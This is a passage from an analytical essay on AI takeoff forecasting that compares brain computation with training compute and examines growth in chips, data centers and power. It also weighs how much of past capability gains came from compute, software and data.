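The comparisons so far cover only the computation needed to run a mind. Developers must also train it, which takes far more. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition model that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

A person learns while living, so the equivalent of training compute is simply the brain's computation over the years it takes to grow up and master a profession. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so at the central estimate this comes to

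10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 9.5 × 10⁸ s ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

The low and high ends give 10²² and 10²⁶.

Our World in Data reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training compute of any notable model, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That equals about 940 human lifetimes of brain computation at the central estimate of the brain's computing power, 94,000 at the low estimate and 9 at the high estimate.

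The figure for GPT-6 Astra is uncertain. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch AI, which collects the data, gives its estimates a margin of error of 3-fold, 10-fold or 31-fold in either direction, depending on the evidence. Even at the low end of the widest margin, training GPT-6 Astra took about 30 lifetimes of brain computation, using the central estimate for the brain. About half of the notable models have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones, so the true record may be higher.

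Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Extrapolating back from GPT-6 Astra at that rate suggests that the largest runs passed 10²⁴ FLOP, the central estimate for a human lifetime's computation, around the start of 2022. The models of that year could write fluent text but could not do a professional's job. So if the central estimate is right, a human lifetime's worth of computation was not enough to produce human abilities with the software of 2022. Developers needed more computation or better software, and they have since used both.

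One possible explanation is that today's software learns inefficiently. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go against itself during training. A person who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000. The program played about 45 times as many, although it also became better than any human player.

Language models may be less wasteful than the ratio of 940 suggests, because they learn much more than one person does. The same model can answer questions about medicine, law and programming in dozens of languages, which is more than anyone could master in a lifetime. But models still make mistakes at work that a competent employee would not, so the comparison is between two quite different sets of abilities.

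A child also has a head start from evolution. The genome is too small to contain much detailed knowledge, but it could well contain an excellent method of learning. If so, the 10²⁴ FLOP figure excludes the computation needed to find that method. Evolution's search took hundreds of millions of years. Human researchers can search far more cleverly, but nobody knows how much longer they will need.

### The same numbers in three arguments

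People who expect a gradual takeoff can point out that nothing dramatic happened when the largest training runs passed the amount of computation a human brain does in a lifetime. Capability kept improving as training compute and software did. They can also use the high end of Carlsmith's range, which puts a lifetime at 10²⁶ FLOP. At the usual rate of growth, the largest runs would have reached that level around the beginning of 2025, not long before AI agents became useful for serious professional work. If that estimate is right, hardware has been the limit for most of the history of AI, and present software is within a factor of about ten of the brain's efficiency. The match in timing is suggestive, but Carlsmith's range spans a factor of 10,000, so it is easy to find an estimate that fits.

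The overhang argument relies on the central estimate of the brain's computing power or a lower one. If a brain can learn a profession with 10²⁴ FLOP and training GPT-6 Astra took 940 times that, an algorithm as efficient as the brain's would yield roughly the thousandfold gain discussed earlier. Byrnes's guess of about 10²² FLOP matches the low estimate, which is thirty years at 10¹³ FLOP/s. His figure is therefore compatible with neuroscience, but optimistic. The brain comparison supports a large possible gain only if matching the brain takes little computing power, and it gives no reason to think that the whole gain would come in one step.

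The gap helps show how long the feedback loop in a software intelligence explosion could run. A factor of 940 is almost ten doublings of efficiency. In the earlier example with r at 1.5, those doublings take about 15 months. The high end leaves room for only about three doublings before AI learns as efficiently as a brain. Efficiency might keep rising after that, since the brain is one working design and not a physical limit, but no living example would show that further gains are possible.

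The gain would mostly be in learning, though, and the basic model of the loop depends on how many researchers a fixed set of chips can run. If Chan and colleagues are roughly right, an automated researcher already needs less computing power than the central estimate for a brain. If a new algorithm learned as efficiently as a person but needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to think at human speed, OpenAI's chips could run at most 1.7 million copies, not 20 million. Those copies might be much better at research, since they could learn a new subject from a few books or experiments. But an explosion that depends on ever more researchers would need software that uses less computing power than a brain, and if the central estimate is right, the brain is no evidence that such software can do everything a person can.

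## How fast computing power is accumulating and how much of it can be combined

Forecasts of takeoff depend on how much hardware a developer could use for a better AI system. The world's total is only an upper limit, because other companies use most of it and the chips in a training run exchange data so often that developers usually keep them on one site. Copies of a finished model barely need to communicate, so a developer can run them almost anywhere it has chips.

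### Supercomputers since 2019

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) contains the longest record of the machines that train AI models. It covers about 500 systems that started running between 2019 and early 2025, found through company announcements and existing lists. Each system had to be on one campus, use chips suited to AI training and have at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. Its trends are based on the 57 systems that ranked among the world's top ten when they started running.

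Performance grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Developers installed more chips and better ones, and the two contributed about equally to the growth. The table compares the leading system of March 2025, the first Colossus site of Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), with what the same trends imply for mid-2030.

| Leading AI supercomputer | Growth per year | March 2025 | June 2030, if trends continue |
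|---|---|---|---|
| Performance (16-bit FLOP/s) | 2.5× | 2 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²² |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Performance per chip (16-bit FLOP/s) | 1.6× | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁶ |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× | $7 billion | $200 billion |
| Power | 2.0× | 300 megawatts | 9 gigawatts |

The machine in the last column would equal all 20 million H100e that companies had bought by the end of 2025.

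The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, partly because Google says little about its machines. Measuring growth from 2019 may also exaggerate it. Pilz and colleagues found several large systems from 2017 and 2018 well above the later trend, though scientists mostly used those for research rather than training large models.

Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than the computing power of the machines. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, part of the growth comes from longer training runs. Runs can't keep getting longer for long. If they started at three months and doubled in length every year, they would last two years after three doublings, and developers would be better off waiting for newer chips.

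### The largest data center

Since August 2024, the record for the largest single data center has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. It stood at about 80,000 H100e in August 2024, 300,000 in June 2025 and 760,000 in May 2026. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has since reached an estimated 1.5 million. Epoch AI estimates the computing power of most sites from the efficiency of the chips each company buys and from the site's power supply, which it works out from satellite images, permits and company statements.

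This trend is based on about ten record-holders. When Epoch AI randomly varied their sizes and dates within the likely errors, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, so the growth may be no faster than in the older dataset. The record for electrical capacity at one site has also grown, doubling every ten months, and more efficient chips account for the rest of the growth in computing power.

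The next few records are easier to predict because they depend on buildings already under construction. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The largest site it expects after that is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100e in January 2028. At the pace of the past two years, the record would double twice by that date, from 1.5 million to 6 million, so the builders' plans imply slower growth.

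A large data center isn't necessarily one large training machine. Colossus 2, for example, serves SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

### The world's stock

Counting chips site by site misses most of them, so Epoch AI estimates the world total from sales. For Nvidia, which accounts for about two-thirds of the capacity, it divides revenue from AI hardware by estimated prices. Its ranges for individual chip types typically span a factor of two. The total leaves out some smaller manufacturers. It also doesn't subtract retired chips, but companies have bought so much of the stock in the past two years that this makes little difference.

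The computing power of chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, from about 90,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to about 530,000 a year later. The H100 itself made up almost 80% of the later figure. Since 2024, quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant, and buyers may be waiting for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

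Growth of 2.5-fold a year fits the data on spending. The average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, so 2.5-fold growth would require spending to rise about 70% a year (2.5 / 1.49 ≈ 1.7). The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital expenditure at about that rate.

At the last full count, 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, about 4 million of them in the final quarter. If quarterly additions have kept growing at the same pace, the total passed 39 million at the end of September 2026 and will be close to 50 million by the end of December. A separate growth figure gives a similar total. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, total computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, which would have raised the 16 million H100e of September 2025 to about 42 million a year later.

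### The share that one model uses

Until recently, the largest training run with a public estimate was that of SpaceXAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In a year, at 40% utilisation, 20 million H100e could perform

20 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ s ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Grok 4's training equals 0.2% of that, or 17 hours of work for all the chips together. GPT-6 Astra's training took nearly twice as much computation, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the stock has also about doubled since the end of 2025. GPT-6 Astra's share is again 0.2% if the stock is 39 million H100e, and 0.15% if it is 50 million.

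A fairer comparison for Grok 4 is the smaller stock of mid-2025, when it came out. Its share of that stock, about 13 million H100e, was roughly 0.3%. The largest known run has therefore grown more slowly than the stock since then, even though training compute previously grew faster. Developers may have made larger runs without disclosing them. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, guesses 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a model that is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. But another post, *My picture of the present in AI*, reaches the same number by assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which also doubles the capacity of the world's chips, so the share would still be under 0.2%.

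A training run lasts less than a year, so its share of a year's computing understates the share of hardware it used while it was running. If GPT-6 Astra's training took 100 days, it used about 270,000 H100e throughout. Around 25 million H100e were probably running in mid-2026, so the run would have used about 1% of them.

But OpenAI could not have done a training run a hundred times larger. At the end of 2025 it had computing power equivalent to 1.7 million H100s, which could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. Training GPT-6 Astra took a little over 4% of that amount, and OpenAI added many more chips during 2026. About half of its computing power went to serving users in 2025, and in 2024, at least, most of the rest went to experiments. OpenAI could have made the run about ten times larger by giving up nearly all its other research for half a year or so, or by turning away customers who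 pay for the chips.

The experiments also help make the large run worthwhile. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explains that developers want to be sure of their algorithms before they commit to a long and expensive run. The article cites Grok 4 as a warning. SpaceXAI trained it on more data than any other model at the time, yet it didn't seem markedly better than smaller rivals, and some people suspect it lacked their algorithmic improvements.

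So the 0.2% figure greatly overstates how much spare capacity a developer can use. But a tenfold increase within one company would still be a sizeable overhang, equal to about 17 months of growth in training compute at the usual rate of fivefold a year. A developer with a sufficiently promising algorithm might well decide that such an increase was worth it.

### How long developers can keep increasing their share

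Epoch AI's Josh You estimated in May 2026 that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's supply. A September update gives figures for each developer. The shares below assume that 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100e, December 2025 | Likely range | Share of the world's working chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million | 11% |
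| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.6–0.7 million | 4% |

Together they had about 6.1 million, or 38%. If chips took six months to install and only 12 million were running, their combined share would be 51%, so it is likely but not certain that they had less than half.

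Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI laboratories use. Google devotes about half of its chips to its cloud business, whose customers include other AI developers, and Meta uses many of its chips to select posts and advertisements for its social networks. Chip ownership is more concentrated than chip use. Epoch AI finds that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A developer that suddenly wanted much more hardware would therefore have only a handful of companies to bargain with, several of which are building their own models.

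AI developers sometimes rent computing power to rivals. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Since a single contract can move that many chips from one leading developer to another, it is more plausible that a breakthrough could spread to hardware outside the company that made it. Cost would still limit how far it could spread, because renting 10 million H100e at that price would cost several hundred billion dollars a year.

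You's calculation of how soon this room for growth would run out is based on the assumption that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's computing power, and that theirs quadruples every year while the world's triples. Their share would then grow by a third each year, doubling to 40% in two and a half years and passing 80% within five.

The world's stock now seems to be growing 2.5-fold a year, not threefold. In that case, the two companies' share would grow by 60% a year, reaching 40% in a year and a half and 80% in three. If all five developers quadrupled their computing power annually, their share would rise from 38% to the entire stock in two years, by the end of 2027. They won't get that far, because other users won't give up all their chips. But the two leaders' spending on computing is growing quickly, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to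 Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Once developers can no longer raise their share, sustaining fourfold growth would require spending on AI hardware and data centers to rise about 2.7-fold a year, even if chips keep improving at their recent pace. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to exceed $7 trillion in 2029, or around 7% of world output. This is why You expects further scaling to require an economic transformation.

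The date when AI reaches human level matters as much for takeoff as the rate at which computing power accumulates. If AI reaches that level in the next two years, its developer will probably still be able to take over chips from other uses. If it does so in the 2030s, the total stock of chips will be much larger, but the leading developers may already be using most of it, leaving less to take over.

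### Combining several data centers

The world has about 39 million H100e, and the largest site has less than 4% of them. Epoch AI's database of AI data centers covers 44% of the world's AI computing power across 86 sites, so the average site in it has about 0.5% of the world total. A training run that used a large part of the stock would have to spread across dozens of sites.

The difficulty comes from how training works. In each step, each group of chips processes a different batch of text and calculates how every parameter should change to improve the model's predictions. The groups then average their results and update their copies of the model. No group can begin the next step until it has the average, because otherwise the copies would start to differ.

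There is even more traffic within each group. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so at least 25 chips have to share one copy. They exchange intermediate results at every layer of the model, many times a second. This traffic has to stay inside a building, on very short and fast connections. Only the averaging between groups is practical over long distances.

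Suppose two sites train this trillion-parameter model together over a link that carries 1 terabit per second, and each step takes 10 seconds of computation. The proposed changes amount to 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, so sending them takes 16 seconds. If the sites exchange changes after every step, the chips spend over 60% of their time waiting.

The sites can instead train separately for 100 steps and then combine their accumulated changes. They then exchange data for 16 seconds after every 1,000 seconds of computation, which takes less than 2% of their time. They can also round the numbers to 4 bits, which cuts the transfer to 4 seconds, or continue computing while the data travels.

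When the two sites exchange updates less often, their copies of the model drift apart. Each site trains its copy for 100 steps without updates from the other, and the average of the two may be worse than a model trained on all the data at every step. The problem gets worse with more sites and longer gaps between exchanges. Developers may also have to adjust the method for each new model, and a mistake on a run of this size would be very expensive.

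In mid-2026, Epoch AI still described networking several campuses into one training cluster as uncommon, and knew of demonstrations only below the scale of the largest runs. But Pilz and colleagues expect that supplying enough power to a single site may become hard, and that companies will respond by spreading training runs over several sites.

Linking just two or three sites would noticeably increase how much computing power can be combined. Microsoft's Fairwater data centers in Atlanta and Wisconsin, both of which OpenAI uses, should have about 740,000 and 890,000 H100e by early 2027, which together would slightly exceed Colossus 2. Google has four data centers in and around Omaha, Lincoln and Council Bluffs, within about 100 kilometers of one another. Each is far smaller than the world's largest site, but in June 2026 they had roughly 510,000 H100e combined, two-thirds as much as the largest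 site had in May.

Pooling a few sites like these looks like an engineering problem that money can solve, but pooling most of the world's chips looks much harder because many different companies run them, they come in several incompatible designs, and most of the buildings have no fast links between them. If a sudden takeoff needed one enormous training run, that run could probably use only a few per cent of the stock.

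Running copies of a model is much easier to spread across sites. If one copy needs ten H100e, all its internal traffic fits within a few neighbouring servers. The copy receives and sends text, which an ordinary internet connection can handle, and it doesn't need to communicate with other copies. A developer has to send the 2-terabyte model to each site only once, which takes 16 seconds over the link above. The 6.1 million H100e that the five leading developers had at the end of 2025 could therefore run 610,000 copies, however many buildings the chips were in.

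Reinforcement learning can also be spread across distant sites. Many copies of a model attempt tasks, the sites send back only the results, and the developer uses the successful attempts to improve the model. As reinforcement learning takes up more of total training compute, the capacity of a single site may limit training less than it did for models that learned almost entirely by predicting text.

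At least in terms of hardware, this makes a software intelligence explosion more likely than a sudden jump from one giant training run. Automated researchers can work in scattered data centers, as human researchers work in scattered offices. Their experiments still need chips, but many of those experiments are small enough to run at one site.

### Construction and power

A one-gigawatt data center takes about two years to build. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range of just over one year to 3.6 years for the large sites that Epoch AI tracks. SpaceXAI built the first phase of Colossus 1, a much smaller site, in 122 days.

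Epoch AI has argued that longer lead times will slow the growth of computing power. A company that wants a few thousand chips can rent them almost immediately, and one that wants tens of thousands can buy them in about half a year. Beyond that, it has to wait one to three years for new data centers and power plants, and the largest plans depend on new chip factories, which take four to five years. On this estimate, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time, so investors who want to see returns before they pay for the next increase have to wait longer each time. A trillion-dollar cluster that the trend would have produced around 2030 would arrive around 2035.

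The slowdown hasn't clearly begun. The essay assumed that OpenAI's computing stock grew 2.2-fold a year, but the company has since committed to tripling its spending in 2026. The long wait for a site larger than Colossus 2 may be an early sign of the slowdown, or just a gap between projects.

Construction times also limit how much AI could speed up its own supply of hardware. If takeoff lasted less than two years, nearly all the large data centers AI could use would already be running or under construction when takeoff began. The stock of hardware would still grow about sixfold in two years if additions kept growing at the present rate, but this growth would come from orders companies had placed before takeoff. Even a very capable AI would have trouble adding much to those orders in time.

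Electricity may become the hardest limit on computing at a single site. Pilz and colleagues think companies could probably obtain 2 million chips and $200 billion for the leading supercomputer of 2030, but it would need 9 gigawatts, which is the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial facility uses. By late 2025, the world's AI data centers together already had tens of gigawatts of capacity, comparable to the peak demand of New York State.

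Better chips won't reduce the total amount of electricity needed. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that computation per watt and computation per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so a dollar's worth of new chips needs about as much electricity as it used to. If spending on chips grows by 70% a year, the power that each year's new chips need will grow by about as much. Splitting a training run between sites helps with local shortages, since each site can draw on a different part of the grid, but the chips still use the same amount of electricity in total.

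### Chip supply and finance

One company, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of its factories are in Taiwan. TSMC depends on a single Dutch supplier, ASML, for the machines that print the finest patterns. Epoch AI found that the bottlenecks in 2025 were advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and the high-bandwidth memory itself, rather than the processors. Three companies make almost all of this memory. A Micron executive said in December 2025 that the gap between demand and supply was the largest in 25 years.

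Memory makers also supply phones, cars and game consoles, and AI has raised prices for all of them. The memory makers can move some production to AI, as chip factories did in earlier years, but eventually they have to build more factories.

The speed gains from using fewer bits per number are also nearly used up. Halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, and over the past decade AI developers went from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower. Future gains will have to come from better designs and smaller components, which may make it harder to keep improving performance per dollar by 49% a year.

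A case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the first thing to stop the growth of frontier computing. The company's revenue has grown quickly enough to attract very large commitments from suppliers and investors. That could change if sales disappointed, because companies have ordered much of the hardware on the assumption that growth will continue. Further growth will also depend more on borrowing or savings, because the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

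If spending stopped growing after 2026, companies would still add more computing power each year because chips would keep improving. Suppose they add 30 million H100e in 2026, bringing the total to 50 million, and then spend the same amount every year while performance per dollar improves by 49% annually. They would add about 45 million H100e in 2027, nearly doubling the total, which would reach about 260 million by the end of 2029. If the total instead kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 780 million by then.

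## How much past capability growth came from computing power

Growth in the chip supply matters for takeoff only to the extent that capability depends on it. That dependence is hard to measure from past progress because training compute grew at the same time as software improved, and researchers who try to separate their effects get very different answers.

### Dividing the credit

Researchers usually estimate how much less training compute a developer needs each year to reach the same ability, and count the whole saving as software progress. The standard estimate used to be a gain of about threefold a year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) summarises the earlier picture: software became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, while training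 compute grew roughly 10 million-fold.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their contributions add on a logarithmic scale. Algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of 22,000, or 4.3 factors of ten, and physical compute grew by a factor of 10 million, or seven factors of ten. Compute therefore accounts for 7 of the 11.3 factors of ten, or 62% of the growth.

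Later estimates of software progress are mostly higher. Ho reviewed them for Epoch AI in February 2026 and gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) found threefold, a 2025 paper by Ho and others found sixfold, and Scher (2025) guessed twentyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how fast compute requirements fall for matching an existing model. This is probably faster than progress at the frontier because followers can learn from the leader's outputs.

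The table shows what each rate implies if training compute grows fivefold a year.

| Software gain per year | Source | Compute's share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Ho's range | 70% |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024; Whitfill and colleagues | 59% |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 47% |
| 10× | Ho's best guess | 41% |
| 20× | Scher | 35% |
| 50× | High end of Ho's range | 29% |
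| 60× | MIRI | 28% |

The estimates vary so much partly because developers rarely publish their training compute and benchmarks become too easy within a few years. Simple trend lines can also give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. At that pace, software would become about 244 million (5¹²) times as efficient in a year.

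More elaborate statistical methods rely on assumptions that may be wrong. Ho's 2024 paper assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. Whitfill pointed out that they don't, and that the true rate of software progress could be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

### Removing one innovation at a time

Gundlach and colleagues trained their own models instead of relying on companies' released models. They took a small Transformer, swapped individual components for older or simpler versions, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimizer, which adjusts the model's parameters, and the method for tracking word order. Most of the newer versions reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 1.5, and the best reduced it by only about a factor of two.

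The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together predicted that a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running summary. The measured advantage was 7.9 times. Published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting up text and *mixture-of-experts* designs, which use only part of the model for each piece of text, bring the combined gain to about 76 times, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

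Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. The first version of their paper reported the figures mentioned earlier, a 6.3-fold advantage at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a 26-fold advantage at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A revised version gives 7.9-fold and 29-fold.

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute because its loss falls faster. According to the fitted curves, halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a Transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM, so each halving multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 18.

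In 2022, researchers found a better balance between model size and data, another scale-dependent innovation. Under the earlier rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much data. Increasing both about 3.2-fold works better. The old rule did little harm in small runs, but the imbalance grew with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023:

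352 (Transformer) × 3.7 (better balance) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

Their own unrounded total is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent innovations account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The first version went up to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, where these innovations accounted for 91%, according to MIT FutureTech.

The LSTM experiments stopped at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves across five orders of magnitude. Ho describes the first version's extrapolation as heroic. A 25% change in the difference between the two slopes could put the total anywhere between 485 and about 36,000. LSTMs might also scale better with more careful tuning, since researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers but have rarely tried to scale LSTMs.

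The total is therefore very uncertain, but other evidence also suggests that the gains from some algorithms depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the benefit of mixture-of-experts designs grows with compute. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain.

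### How more compute can look like better software

Scale-dependence makes it hard to say what counts as software progress. In the revised paper, the reducible part of the loss follows these two lines:

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

Suppose a developer switches to Transformers and trains one with 10²⁰ FLOP. An LSTM would need about 5.4 × 10²² FLOP to do as well, so the new software is 540 times as efficient. The developer then keeps the same software but increases training compute fivefold a year. After 4.3 years, the latest Transformer is trained with 10²³ FLOP, and an LSTM would need about 7.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, so the same software is now 7,900 times as efficient as an LSTM.

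With no change in the software, efficiency has risen 15-fold, or nearly twofold a year, when measured against the LSTM, but hasn't risen at all when measured against the first Transformer. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes argues that this effect explains most of the threefold annual gain in Ho's 2024 paper. Ho now agrees that almost all existing estimates were misleading, because they missed this effect and the contribution of data.

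That 15-fold gain required more compute, but it also depended on the architecture, since an LSTM would have made much poorer use of the same chips. Using the first version of the paper, Forethought calculates that if training compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen only 155-fold between 2017 and 2025, rather than 21,400-fold. It would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of that 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer.

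Software work can also look like growth in compute. Byrnes imagines a company that buys more chips and sees utilisation fall from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to keep busy. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. Counting only operations would show growth in compute and no software progress, though the extra chips would have been far less useful without the engineers' work. Byrnes suspects that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included such work when he guessed that software improves about fourfold a year. If so, multiplying that figure by the growth in compute would count the same gain twice.

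### A comparison of 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, divide the credit in a different way. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their training compute and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They then fitted this equation, leaving out a constant:

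log-odds of score = 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + remainder

The log-odds of a score p are ln(p / (1 − p)). With this coefficient, ten times as much compute raises a score of 50% to about 69%. The period term represents improvements that all developers share, and the company term represents methods that only one developer has. The remainder covers whatever is specific to a single model.

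Compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores among all 809 models, and 45% among those from major developers. Company-specific methods account for 14% to 18%, and shared progress for much less. These figures are averages over every possible order of adding the factors to the equation, because the order affects each factor's share. The largest part of the variation, 47% in the full sample, is specific to individual models.

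Shared progress accounts for a small share partly because the sample covers only two and a half years, while compute differs more than a thousandfold between small and large models. Shared methods still became 7.5 times as efficient between the first and last parts of the period, which are about 1.6 years apart. That is an improvement of about 3.5 times a year, close to the old standard.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They compare Llama 2 70B, which scored 30% after a correction for guessing, with GPT-4.5, which scored 85%. Of the 2.5 rise in log-odds, compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company-specific methods 0.3. The remainder was −1.3 because GPT-4.5 scored lower than the equation predicts for such a large model.

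Mertens and colleagues use an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, which looks too high. It is eight times the estimate for Grok 4, which Epoch AI still listed as the largest known training run in mid-2026. If GPT-4.5 took only as much compute as Grok 4, then with the same coefficient, compute would account for about 2.2 of the 2.5 points, or almost 90% of the gain. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without such estimates and still found that compute was the main source of frontier gains.

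The choice of models to include matters more. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by only 0.47, and the period term rises by 0.80. Converting the second number into an equivalent amount of compute gives

10^(0.80 / 0.47) ≈ 50

so the shared gain is about 50-fold instead of 7.5-fold. That is more than tenfold a year, close to Ho's best guess. A sample of 61 models is too small to settle the matter, but the result shows how much the division can change within one dataset.

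Software matters most below the frontier. The smallest amount of compute that a major developer's model needed to reach 15% on the exam fell 50-fold, or 8,000-fold if small developers are included. So compute can be the main reason the best model improves even while software is the main reason a given ability becomes cheaper to achieve.

### Better data

Ho's best guess of tenfold a year implies that software became about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, but the two models' designs aren't very different. Scale-dependence might explain part of this mismatch, and better data might explain a lot of the rest.

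Ho thinks the best argument for data's importance comes from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Early language models learned from web pages that nobody had selected carefully. Developers now filter that text, adjust the mix of sources and add large amounts of synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do. They spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. Millidge also cites Microsoft's small Phi models, which learned largely from synthetic text. Such training data may help explain why Mertens and colleagues find Microsoft's models about 60 times as compute-efficient as those of small developers. If so, some of the advantage they attribute to company-specific technology comes from data.

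Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) directly measures how much newer data and model designs improved training efficiency. Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author trained combinations of published model designs and public datasets from various years between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data made training 12 times as efficient, while replacing the model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. Replacing both made it about 15 times as efficient over six years, or 1.57 times per year, well short of the 44 times that multiplying the two separate gains would suggest.

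This is good evidence for Millidge's view at small scale, but the largest of these runs used about a hundred-millionth of GPT-6 Astra's compute. Small models can't absorb much, so they benefit from carefully selected text, whereas a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Some of the best design improvements also do little for a small model, because they mainly stop very large runs from failing.

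Synthetic data can also lead researchers to undercount compute. When a large model writes the text used to train a small one, researchers usually count only the compute used in the small model's training run. They then attribute the gains from the large model's compute to better software.

Byrnes gives data a large role as well. He thinks that changes to the learning algorithm itself, apart from the Transformer and the correction of 2022, have made training less than ten times as efficient since 2018, or about 30% better a year. As a check, he uses nanochat, a recent small model that costs $73 to train and performs about as well as GPT-2, which cost around $43,000 in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold saving might break down as

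6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (engineering) × 8 (data) = 600

These factors are guesses, and Byrnes says he has no experience training language models. But they show that costs can fall very far without rapid progress in algorithms.

Byrnes takes this history as modest support for his expectation of a sudden takeoff. If researchers usually get close to the best that an approach allows soon after they start using it, a new kind of AI would not need years of refinement. The same history makes a software intelligence explosion look less likely if it relies on hundreds of small algorithmic improvements, since there may not be many left to find. Improvements could still come from better data. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt points out that automated researchers could improve datasets by trial and error, training models on different versions and comparing the results.

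### Reasoning models

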